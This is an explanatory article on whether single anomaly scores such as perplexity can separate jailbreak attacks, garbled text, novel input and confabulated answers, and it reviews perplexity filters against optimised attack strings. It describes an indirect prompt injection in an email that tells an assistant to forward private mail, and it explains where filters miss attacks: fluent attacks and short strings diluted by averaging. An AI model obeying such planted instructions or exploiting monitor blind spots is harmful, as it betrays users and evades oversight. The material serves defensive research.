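# Can a single anomaly signal tell apart attacks, nonsense, novelty and confabulation?

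## Four conditions and the signals meant to catch them

An anomaly signal is a single number that a monitor computes from a model's inputs, outputs or internal values and compares with a threshold to flag something unusual. A language model writes text by predicting one word after another, and the signal is often a by-product of that prediction, such as how improbable the user's text was, how widely the probability was spread over possible answers, or how large the values inside the network grew. These numbers take very little computation, and engineers use them both to filter hostile prompts and to flag answers that may be false.

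At least four conditions can change an anomaly signal: attacks, nonsense, novelty and confabulation. The people who run the model would want to block an attack, discard garbled text, let an unfamiliar but honest question through, and check or withhold an invented answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty about confidence scores. A model should abstain or look the fact up when it lacks one, but ask the user when the question leaves out something essential. Most existing methods produce one score for both cases.

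### Attack, nonsense, novelty, confabulation

An *attack* is an input that someone writes to make a model do what its makers forbid or its user does not want. One kind is a jailbreak, which targets the maker's restrictions, for example by asking for a poison recipe as part of a bedtime story. Attackers can also plant instructions in material that the model will read later. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a user who asks an assistant to summarize unread emails when one of them contains an instruction to forward the user's private mail to the attacker.

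That email is an attack because of the intent behind it. The sentence "forward my unread mail to this address" is a chore if the user typed it and a theft if a stranger planted it. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow planted instructions, since nothing in its input marks them as illegitimate. They compare this to a battery, where how often it fails is a question of safety and how easily an enemy can make it fail from a distance is a question of security. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, and leave flaws such as plain inaccuracy out of scope.

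Attacks can look very different from one another. A *fluent attack*, like the email, is written in ordinary language. An *optimised-string attack* contains text that a search program found by trying many variations and keeping those that made the model more likely to comply. The result looks like random characters or words to a human reader.

*Nonsense* is text with no recoverable meaning and no hostile purpose. It can come from a cat on a keyboard, software that decodes a document with the wrong character set, or a stuck process that sends the same word four thousand times. Text can look like nonsense and still have a recoverable meaning, as a paragraph in a simple cipher does.

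*Novelty* is valid, meaningful input unlike the model's training data, such as a question about last week's election, a letter in a language with few speakers, or code in an obscure dialect. Whether an input is novel depends on the model, so last week's election stops being novel once a newer model has trained on the news reports. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), a survey, uses horses to distinguish three related statistical terms. If horses are the normal data, a zebra is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A Falabella, a very small breed of horse, is an outlier because it is a rare draw from the normal distribution. A new breed is a novelty because the normal distribution itself has changed. The survey notes that some researchers use these terms interchangeably. For text, the equivalents of both the zebra and the new breed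 would count as novelty in the sense above, provided the input is meaningful.

A wider term is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), which describes data from a different source than the training data. Vassilev and colleagues define it as data that come from another time than the training data, and perhaps from another setting or changed conditions as well. The definition doesn't require the data to make sense. A page of random characters is out-of-distribution, and so is a well-formed question in Faroese if the training data contained no Faroese. Even a perfect OOD detector therefore couldn't tell nonsense from novelty.

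A *confabulation* is a fluent answer that the model makes up without the knowledge to support it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. The answers all read like a textbook, but one described the protein as an inhibitor of the mTOR signalling pathway, another gave it a role in the cell's internal skeleton, and another described it as suppressing part of meiosis.

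Whether an answer is a confabulation depends on how it relates to the truth, but the definition is slightly wider than what experimenters can measure. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked several times, under identical instructions, for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, and the right answer may be as much of a guess as the wrong one. Experimenters can't look up what a model doesn't know, so they compare its answers with a reference and count the wrong ones as confabulations, which means that correct guesses are counted as knowledge.

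Researchers also disagree about what "confabulation" means. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to all false content that a model states confidently, including answers that contradict the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A companion blog post from OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, describes a test that anyone can run, which is to ask the question again and see whether the answer changes (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) nearly reverses this usage, although Yarin Gal also co-wrote the Farquhar paper. It defines a confabulation as a confident error that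 persists through every rewording of the question and every change of settings, and calls an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion".

From here on, *confabulation* is used broadly to cover two kinds of error. An *unstable* confabulation changes when someone asks the question again, and a *repeatable* one stays the same. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these "inconsistent" and "self-consistent" errors and gives an exact test for telling them apart. The researchers take the answer a model gives with no randomness, generate fifteen more with some randomness, and check by machine whether the answers imply one another. A wrong answer is repeatable only if all sixteen mean the same thing. The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Unstable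 errors became much rarer as the models grew, while repeatable errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

This split differs from the one Kim and colleagues draw. A model that gives a different wrong answer every time is unstable by Tan and colleagues' test but confabulating by Kim and colleagues' test, because the right answer never appears. On factual questions that two mid-sized models had answered wrongly, Kim and colleagues found that some rewording or change of settings recovered the correct answer in 62% of cases. In 36% nothing did, and the models stayed confident throughout. The broad sense of confabulation also includes errors that a model learned from a popular misconception in its training data, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a separate mechanism. Including them loses precision, but this is hard to avoid because a learned error and an invented one look alike when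 the only evidence is the same wrong answer sixteen times.

Attack, nonsense and novelty are properties of an input, and confabulation is a property of an output, so several can be present in one exchange. An attack in a rare language is novel as well as hostile. An optimised attack string looks like nonsense, and a reader can tell it from keyboard mashing only by knowing its origin or its effect on the model. Novelty can also produce confabulation. Kim and colleagues say that one cause of the errors that no rewording fixes is missing training data, for instance about events after a model's cut-off date. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives a related explanation, that a model answers questions beyond its knowledge because its training rewarded fluent answers more than abstention.

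Unfamiliarity and error are only loosely linked, though. A model may handle an unfamiliar dialect of code correctly but make a mistake about a well-known drug. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore treats detecting errors on familiar data and detecting data from a different distribution as separate tasks.

### Where the numbers come from

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Heintz's lecture slides, *LLM LE2 VT2026 Basics* (2026), illustrate this with the phrase "and thanks for all the". "Fish" has probability 0.70, "memories" 0.10, "support" and "help" 0.05 each, and so on down to "fun" at 0.01. Words that hardly fit also have a probability. For example, slides from Stanford University (2025) use nearly the same phrase,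 and their list of candidates starts with "aardvark".

The model writes by picking one token, appending it to the text and repeating the computation. A monitor scores a text that somebody else wrote by running the same computation and recording, at each position, the probability of the token that actually came next. So a prompt can have a score before the model has answered.

Between the tokens and the probabilities lies a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its own contribution to that list. Slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an engineering college, picture the running total as a stream, one for each token. Inside a layer, the attention part carries information from one token's stream into another's, and the feedforward part works on a single token at a time. The numbers in the vector at a given layer are the model's *activations*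 there. After the last layer the model computes a raw score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Most of the common anomaly signals are short formulas on top of these quantities. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that appeared. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it,

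$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, "fish" has a surprisal of 0.36 in the example above and "fun" has 4.6. A real word can be very surprising in the wrong place. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) observe in *N-gram Language Models* that "blue" is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" and "refrigerator" is not.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of $N$ tokens:

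$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t\right)$$

In *N-Grams and Language Models*, Singh (2024) interprets perplexity as an average branching factor. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict as if every step were a choice among 20 equally likely words. A sequence of four tokens, each with probability 0.70, has a perplexity of 1.4. If one of the four has probability 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises to 4.1.

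*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, whichever of them then appears:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If both are 0.5, it is 0.69, the maximum for two options. Entropy is the expected surprisal, and a single token's surprisal can be far from it. In the 0.9/0.1 case, the unlikely token has a surprisal of 2.3 even though the entropy is low.

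The same formula works over whole answers, and *semantic entropy* applies it to the meanings of several sampled answers instead of their wording. High entropy does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. Goloburda and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. This request has many correct answers, so a model that spreads its probability over camels, scorpions and lizards is behaving reasonably.

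The *norm* of a vector is its length. For a vector of activations $h$ with $d$ entries,

$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

An *activation norm* measures the length of a network's activation vector but not its direction. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5, though they point in different directions.

### Thresholds and error rates

A monitor acts on a signal by flagging every case that scores above a chosen threshold. Two rates describe how well the threshold works. The *detection rate* is the share of target cases flagged, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases flagged. If three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 4, and two attacks score 3 and 5, a threshold of 2.5 catches both attacks but also flags one of the three harmless prompts, while a threshold of 4.5 raises no false alarms but misses one of the attacks. No threshold can separate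 the attacks from the harmless prompts here, because one harmless prompt scores higher than one attack.

To compare signals without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random target case scores above a random harmless one. In the example, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the signal ranks more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

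Surprisal and entropy differ more on this measure than their formulas suggest. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each detected answers without support in the evidence, using Llama 3 8B's answers to questions about a supplied passage. Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.73 and token surprisal 0.63. Tong and colleagues note that a model can give high probability to every word of an unsupported answer, which keeps surprisal low.

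The choice of target cases matters at least as much as the choice of signal. Tan and colleagues measured semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions and found an AUROC of 0.88 for unstable errors and 0.46 for repeatable ones. A test set that mixed the two would have given a figure in between, without showing that the signal was useless for repeatable errors.

Such figures measure *detection*, which means judging that something is unusual. *Identification* means judging which condition is present, and testing it requires comparing one condition with another instead of with ordinary text. Suppose that ordinary English prompts have perplexities near 20, while optimised-string attacks and honest questions in Faroese both have perplexities around 500. A threshold of 100 detects nearly every attack, and the AUROC for attacks against ordinary prompts is close to 1, but for attacks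 against Faroese questions it is about 0.5. If the harmless half of the test set is all in English, the measured false alarm rate will also be near zero, even though the monitor will block almost everyone who writes in Faroese.

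## What one number can and cannot tell apart

A threshold on perplexity could not separate the optimised strings from the Faroese questions because both scored around 500. The same problem arises with any signal whose values overlap. Let $f_k(s)$ be how often condition $k$ produces the score $s$, and let $\pi_k$ be how common that condition is. Bayes' rule gives the probability that condition $k$ lies behind the score:

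$$P(k \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k f_k(s)}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j(s)}$$

This equals 1 only if no other condition that occurs produces that score. Otherwise the monitor can only give odds, which depend on how common each condition is as well as on the score. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes the same limit for whole inputs, where no detector can avoid errors if some inputs could have come from either distribution. Scores overlap far more easily than inputs do, because inputs that look nothing alike can get the same score.

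### The best test depends on the alternative

Where scores overlap, some errors are unavoidable, and the remaining choice is which cases to flag. In 1933 the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out the best choice when there are exactly two possibilities. Suppose an observation $x$ comes either from a default distribution $p_0$ or from an alternative $p_1$. Among all tests with the same false alarm rate, the one with the highest detection rate flags the points where the *likelihood ratio* is above some constant $c$:

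$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} > c$$

An exchange argument shows why. If we swap part of the region this rule flags for other points, keeping the false alarm rate fixed, we lose more detections than we gain, because every point removed has a ratio above $c$ and every point added has a ratio of at most $c$.

The formula includes the alternative $p_1$, so the best test can change when the alternative does. Neyman and Pearson illustrate this by testing a hypothesis about the mean of a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose spread is known. If all the alternatives have means higher than the hypothesized one, the best test flags high sample averages, and the same cut-off is best against all of them. If they all have lower means, the best test flags low averages. If both higher and lower means are possible, no single test is best against all the alternatives, and a test that covers both sides is, in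 their words, "one of compromise".

"Unlike normal data" therefore doesn't define a best test, because it specifies $p_0$ but not $p_1$. Neyman and Pearson discuss the old question of whether a tight group of stars is a real system or a coincidence. They doubt that a tiny probability of such a group arising by coincidence is, by itself, evidence for any other cause.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the problem remains even with perfect knowledge of the data. They built an artificial prediction task, choosing the true curve, the noise and the density of the training data, so they could calculate the ideal score for each purpose. One stretch of the curve oscillated quickly, another had little training data, and another was very noisy. The ideal score for avoiding errors of any kind flagged the noisy stretch, while the ideal score for OOD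 detection flagged the stretch with little training data. A score for avoidable error, meaning error that a perfect model would not make, flagged the places where the fitted curve was wrong.

Paplhám and colleagues found something similar with real images. They ranked fourteen methods by OOD detection and again by how well they found avoidable error, using photographs that had each been labelled by about fifty people. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the OOD images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they did not, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The best method for detecting unfamiliar images may therefore be a poor choice for detecting mistakes. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses the same lemma to derive the best score for detecting mistakes, which is a different likelihood ratio that compares inputs the classifier gets right with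 inputs it gets wrong.

More normal data wouldn't supply the missing information either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no guarantee of successful detection can hold for every combination of normal and OOD distributions. *SCOD* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that must reject both OOD inputs and their own likely mistakes. Without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm can reliably learn the best rule from normal data alone.

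### Improbable inputs and OOD inputs

Perplexity and many other signals measure only how probable an input is under a model of normal data, usually written $p(x)$. Flagging inputs with low $p(x)$ also implicitly assumes a distribution for abnormal inputs. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out that this rule is the likelihood-ratio test against a uniform distribution over all possible inputs. For text of a fixed length, that means every sequence of tokens is equally likely. So if the model's probabilities are accurate for normal text, a perplexity threshold is the best possible test for detecting tokens picked at random, but not necessarily for detecting a well-written attack.

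The quantity a monitor needs is $p(\text{OOD} \mid x)$, the probability that an input comes from somewhere else given what it looks like. In the form of odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

where ID means in-distribution and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD. A model of normal data supplies only the last denominator. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show what goes wrong with a one-dimensional example. Normal data follow $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow $N(2,1)$. The likelihood ratio works out to $e^{2x-2}$, which rises steadily with $x$, so the best test flags large values of $x$.

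A threshold on $p(x)$ flags values far from zero on either side. The points $3$ and $-3$ are equally improbable under the normal data, so they get the same score. But the OOD density is about 55 times the normal density at $3$ and about 1/3,000 of it at $-3$. Using the correct $p(x)$ as the score gives an AUROC of 0.86, while using $x$ itself gives 0.92, the highest any score can reach here.

Li and colleagues then ask which model $N(\mu,1)$ would detect the OOD data best. The model with $\mu = 0$ describes the normal data best, but the ideal for detection is $\mu = -\infty$. A model centred very far to the left gives larger values of $x$ lower densities, which is the right ranking here. A model that describes normal data better can therefore be worse at detecting OOD data. Their experiments on image classifiers found a related mismatch in the networks' activations.

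Their example with pets is closer to what happens with language. Suppose the normal data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common overall. A model that tracks each breed will typically give a picture of a dog a hundredth of the probability it gives a picture of a cat. These probabilities are accurate, but they don't help to find pictures of aeroplanes. Similarly, a prompt can be improbable because it contains an unusual surname, which has no bearing on whether it is an attack.

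Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, go further and argue that $p(x)$ doesn't determine which points are anomalous. Infinitely many regions contain exactly 95% of a bell curve. The usual choice leaves out the tails, but another leaves out a strip in the middle. The density also depends on the coordinates. A reversible change of coordinates can stretch and squeeze the scale until every point has the same density, although the objects themselves haven't changed. The likelihood ratio stays the same because both densities change by the same factor. The argument applies to continuous quantities such as activation vectors. A sequence of tokens has a probability instead of a density, and renaming the tokens doesn't change it.

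### What later steps cannot recover

Processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source, a result known in information theory as the *data-processing inequality*. Here the source is the condition, which shapes the input from which the monitor computes its number. Further analysis of that number alone therefore cannot add information about the condition. If two conditions produce the same distribution of scores, they cannot be separated by a second threshold, a neural network trained on a million labelled scores, or an analyst with a chart of past alarms. To separate them, the monitor has to measure something else about the input or the model.

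Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to classifiers. A classifier computes its label scores from the previous layer's features, so if familiar and unfamiliar images have the same features, no method based on the label scores can tell the images apart.

One number can still carry everything relevant to a choice between two conditions, because the likelihood ratio does exactly that. With six conditions, a full answer consists of six probabilities that add up to one, so five of them can vary freely. A position on a single scale can't generally track five quantities. (A contrived number could hide five others in its digits, but a threshold couldn't read them.)

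This invented example shows how a signal can detect anomalies well but identify their type poorly. Suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 1 under all six conditions and only its mean differs between them. The monitor flags scores above 2. The values in the last column hold if the conditions are equally common.

| Condition (invented figures) | Mean score | Share flagged at a threshold of 2 | Probability of the condition at a score of exactly 4 |
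|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input and answer | 0 | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| Fluent attack | 0 | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| Unstable confabulation | 1 | 15.9% | 0.5% |
| Novelty | 2 | 50% | 7% |
| Nonsense | 4 | 97.7% | 49% |
| Optimised-string attack | 4.5 | 99.4% | 43% |

The monitor flags half of all novel inputs, which are harmless. It flags fluent attacks exactly as often as ordinary inputs, at every threshold. A test set containing only ordinary inputs and optimised strings would hide both problems, and the monitor would look like an excellent attack detector, with an AUROC above 0.99. A score of 4 is fairly strong evidence that something is odd, but it gives little indication of whether somebody is attacking the model or has uploaded a corrupted file.

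Even with extra thresholds, the best rule for naming the condition from the score is right only 44% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. It picks the condition whose mean is closest to the score, with cut points at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 4.25, and it has to give fluent attacks and ordinary input the same label. By the data-processing inequality, no classifier that uses only this score can do better.

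The probabilities also depend on how common each condition is. If optimised strings were a tenth as common as each of the other conditions, the probability that a score of 4 came from an optimised string would fall from 43% to 7%, and the probability that it came from nonsense would rise to 81%.

### When one number is enough

A single number identifies a condition perfectly if the scores for that condition never overlap with the scores for anything else. If nonsense always scored above 10 and everything else below 8, a threshold of 9 would always separate them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* proves a version of this for learned detectors, showing that detection is learnable when the normal data fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no OOD data.

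Overlap also matters much less if only one unusual condition ever occurs. Suppose an internal tool summarises scanned documents, nobody has a motive to attack it, and every document is of a familiar type. With the invented figures, and with ordinary input and nonsense equally common, a score of 4 would mean odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of a garbled scan. This reading depends on the setting ruling out the other explanations, which it no longer does once an outsider can submit a document.

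A monitor can also do without identification if every anomaly gets the same response. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that a single threshold is then optimal, for a classifier that either answers or rejects the input. But the number it applies to is a sum of two others:

$$s(x) = r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)$$

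Here $r(x)$ is the classifier's expected error on $x$ if $x$ is familiar, and $g(x)$ is the likelihood ratio of OOD to normal data. The penalty is $\varepsilon_2$ for answering an OOD input and $\varepsilon_3$ for correctly rejecting one. The classifier rejects $x$ when $s(x)$ exceeds $\varepsilon_1$, the penalty for rejecting a familiar input.

Franc and colleagues compared such combinations on synthetic data, requiring the classifier to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The classifier mislabeled 15.7% of the accepted familiar inputs with the OOD ratio alone and 13.3% with the best combination, although both scores had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting OOD inputs. Expected error alone could not meet the requirements. The right weight depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common OOD inputs are, so it can differ between deployments. A sum is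 also not enough when different kinds of input need different responses. A difficult but familiar question and an easy but unfamiliar one can have the same sum, and only one of them may need a human reviewer.

On some datasets, one score can also serve two purposes. In experiments by Paplhám and colleagues on the photographs with fifty labels, the images with the most total error also tended to have the most avoidable error, so the rankings by these two measures had a correlation of 0.96. On a set of tree photographs, where the models learned from the full spread of human labels, the correlation fell to 0.25.

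### Conditions that lower the score

Every condition in the invented example raised the score or left it unchanged, but some conditions lower a signal. A page that repeats one word is easy to predict after the first few lines, so its average surprisal should be low, and an alarm for high surprisal would miss it.

Zhang and Wischik give the simplest mathematical case. Normal data follow $N(0,1)$ and OOD data follow $N(0,\varepsilon^2)$ with a small $\varepsilon$, so the OOD data cluster around zero, where the normal density is highest. Under the normal model, the average log-density of the OOD data is $(1-\varepsilon^2)/2$ higher than that of the normal data. The likelihood ratio of OOD to normal data peaks at zero, so the best test flags the points that are most probable under the normal model. They cite an experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues in which this seems to happen with real images.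 A model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of the same kind as its training data. The pictures of house numbers have roughly the same average as those photographs but vary less.

A *two-sided threshold* flags scores that are either unusually high or unusually low. At the same false alarm rate, it catches fewer of the high scores than a one-sided threshold does. With a normal score of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a one-sided threshold at 1.64 gives a false alarm rate of 5% and catches 64% of a condition with mean 2. Two-sided limits at −1.96 and 1.96 have the same false alarm rate but catch only 52%. They also catch 52% of a condition with mean −2, nearly all of which the one-sided threshold misses.

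*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) builds on this idea with a detector that flags inputs whose probability is far above or below the usual value. The motivation is that when $d$ is large, nearly all samples from a bell curve in $d$ dimensions lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. Hardly any lie near the centre, even though the density is highest there. The detector succeeded in many cases where a plain density threshold had failed, but its results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

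Li and colleagues object that "usual" again depends on what one measures. The centre of that bell curve is very unusual in its distance from zero, but if the monitor measures the average of the coordinates, the centre is usual and many points at distance $\sqrt{d}$ can look extreme. So even with a two-sided threshold, somebody still has to decide which differences matter.

A single score can partly identify what caused an alarm if the alarm records whether the score crossed its upper or lower limit. Endlessly repeated text would then set off a different alarm from random characters, but all the conditions that raise the score would still set off the same one.

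## Perplexity of the prompt

A perplexity filter scores a prompt before the model answers it and flags text that a language model predicts badly. Researchers proposed these filters in 2023, soon after Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for optimised strings. The strings looked so odd that their perplexity seemed likely to expose them.

### How the filter works

The filter computes the text's perplexity with a scoring model and flags the text if the result is above a threshold. The scoring model can be the one that will answer the prompt or a separate, smaller one.

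Because perplexity averages over the whole prompt, it can hide a short strange passage. If a text consists of a readable part with $n_r$ tokens and a strange part with $n_s$ tokens, then

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{n_r \log \mathrm{PPL}_r + n_s \log \mathrm{PPL}_s}{n_r + n_s}$$

Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 30, and the 20-token optimised string after it has a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of 387. If the same string follows a 480-token email with a perplexity of 30, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 37.

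A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the text if any stretch scores too high. With consecutive windows of ten tokens, at least one window falls entirely inside a 20-token string, however long the email is. But a long text has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless window had a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text with 100 windows would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* flags individual tokens instead, using neighbouring tokens as additional evidence.

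A perplexity filter also needs a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a list of harmful requests in plain English. Their filter therefore lets all of those requests through by design, and the model has to refuse them. Shi and colleagues instead set the threshold for Google's Gemini models so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. They scored only the retrieved email, the part an outsider can write.

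### Optimised strings and false alarms

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on harmful requests followed by optimised 20-token strings. Five chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, scored the prompts. The windowed filter caught essentially all the attacks with every model. The plain filter did too, except with ChatGLM, where it missed 1%.

Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for comparing chat models. On average, the plain filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of the instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The rates varied a lot between scoring models. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco. They concluded that rejecting about one harmless query in ten would be untenable, and suggested that a system could pass flagged prompts to other defences, such as paraphrasing, instead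 of discarding them.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used much more harmless text, about 175,000 prompts from seven collections. They generated 1,407 attack prompts with the same search program and scored them with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that they counted as real attacks were above 200. Some of the harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks.

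Alon and Kamfonas call false alarms "a significant challenge" for a plain threshold, but they report F2 scores instead of a false alarm rate. This score combines the number of attacks caught (TP), attacks missed (FN) and false alarms (FP), and gives extra weight to catching attacks:

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

The missing counts can be estimated from the published scores. The test set contained 359 attacks with optimised strings, 23 attacks written by people and roughly 26,000 harmless prompts. The paper gives each score with and without the human-written attacks, which provides two equations. Solving them, on the assumption that the plain thresholds missed all 23 human-written attacks as the paper's best classifier did, gives the counts below, shown as ranges because the published scores are rounded.

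| Rule | Optimised strings caught, of 359 | Harmless prompts flagged, of about 26,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 351 to 359 | 230 to 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 327 to 341 | 20 to 90 |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 355 | 1 |

The false alarm rate was therefore about 1% at a threshold of 400 and at most 0.4% at 1,000, far below the 6.3% that Jain and colleagues measured. The studies used different scoring models, thresholds and harmless prompts, any of which could explain the gap. Two thirds of Alon and Kamfonas's harmless prompts came from a single dataset for training models to follow instructions, so their rates mostly apply to that kind of text.

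The last row of the table shows their main proposal, a classifier made of many small decision trees that uses the prompt's length in tokens as well as its perplexity. Length helps because the attacks consisted of a complete request plus a long string, while many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were only a few words long. The classifier thus learned to recognize the output of this particular search program, and it would not distinguish a long harmless prompt with high perplexity from an attack.

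Such prompts could be common in some languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that text in Bangla, Hindi or Urdu can easily take three to five times as many tokens as English. A short question in Bangla could have as many tokens as a full English request with an attack string attached. Alon and Kamfonas did not test this, but it is a reason to doubt that their count of one false alarm would hold for users around the world.

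### Optimised strings and random tokens

These experiments compared attacks with ordinary text, so they measured detection. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) comes closest to testing identification, because it compared optimised prompts with strings of random tokens. Cherepanova and Zou used the search program to find 20-token prompts that would make a model produce a chosen sentence. They took 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a list of harmful statements. They then measured the perplexity of the prompts under Llama 2 7B.

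The optimised prompts had an average score of 11.73, random tokens 11.56 and natural prompts 4.10. The paper calls these figures perplexity, but they appear to be the logarithm of perplexity, which is what its formula computes. If so, the perplexities are about 124,000, 105,000 and 60.

The reported spreads were 0.60 for optimised prompts, 0.86 for random tokens and 1.12 for natural prompts. If these are standard deviations across prompts and the scores roughly follow bell curves, the AUROC is very close to 1 for optimised against natural prompts, but about 0.56, barely better than guessing, for optimised prompts against random tokens. Perplexity is therefore almost no help in telling whether a strange string came from a search program or from chance.

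Cherepanova and Zou did find a difference in entropy, though not in the entropy of a model's predictions. They pooled all the prompts of each type and calculated how uncertain a token is when the previous one is known. This entropy was 13.08 for optimised prompts, 13.35 for random tokens and 12.06 for natural prompts. The figures varied by only about 0.01 or less across random subsets of the prompts, so the optimised prompts do have some structure that random strings lack. A filter can't use this measure on a single 20-token prompt because it depends on how often pairs of tokens occur across many prompts.

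Cherepanova and Zou also projected the last layer's activations at the end of each prompt onto a two-dimensional map, where optimised, random and natural prompts formed separate clusters. They did not train a classifier on the activations, so the map doesn't give an error rate. But the clusters suggest that the activations contain information about the prompt's type, which a filter loses when it reduces everything to one average.

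Llama and Vicuna models typically responded to random tokens with a message that the question made no sense, while a successful optimised prompt produced the exact target sentence. Removing or replacing one token stopped more than 70% of the successful prompts from working. These damaged prompts are harmless but would still have far higher perplexity than ordinary text, so a perplexity filter would flag them as readily as the working versions.

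Three quarters of the target sentences were harmless, including a description of a footballer. The experiment therefore compares optimised text with random text, which is slightly different from comparing attacks with nonsense. Perplexity would be even less likely to reveal whether the person who ran the search meant harm.

### Valid text that scores high

Honest prompts that are novel or careless can score as high as attacks. In one example, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237, but "This film is goodd" 1,045. The single typo pushes the sentence over Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000 because the sentence has so few other tokens to bring the average down.

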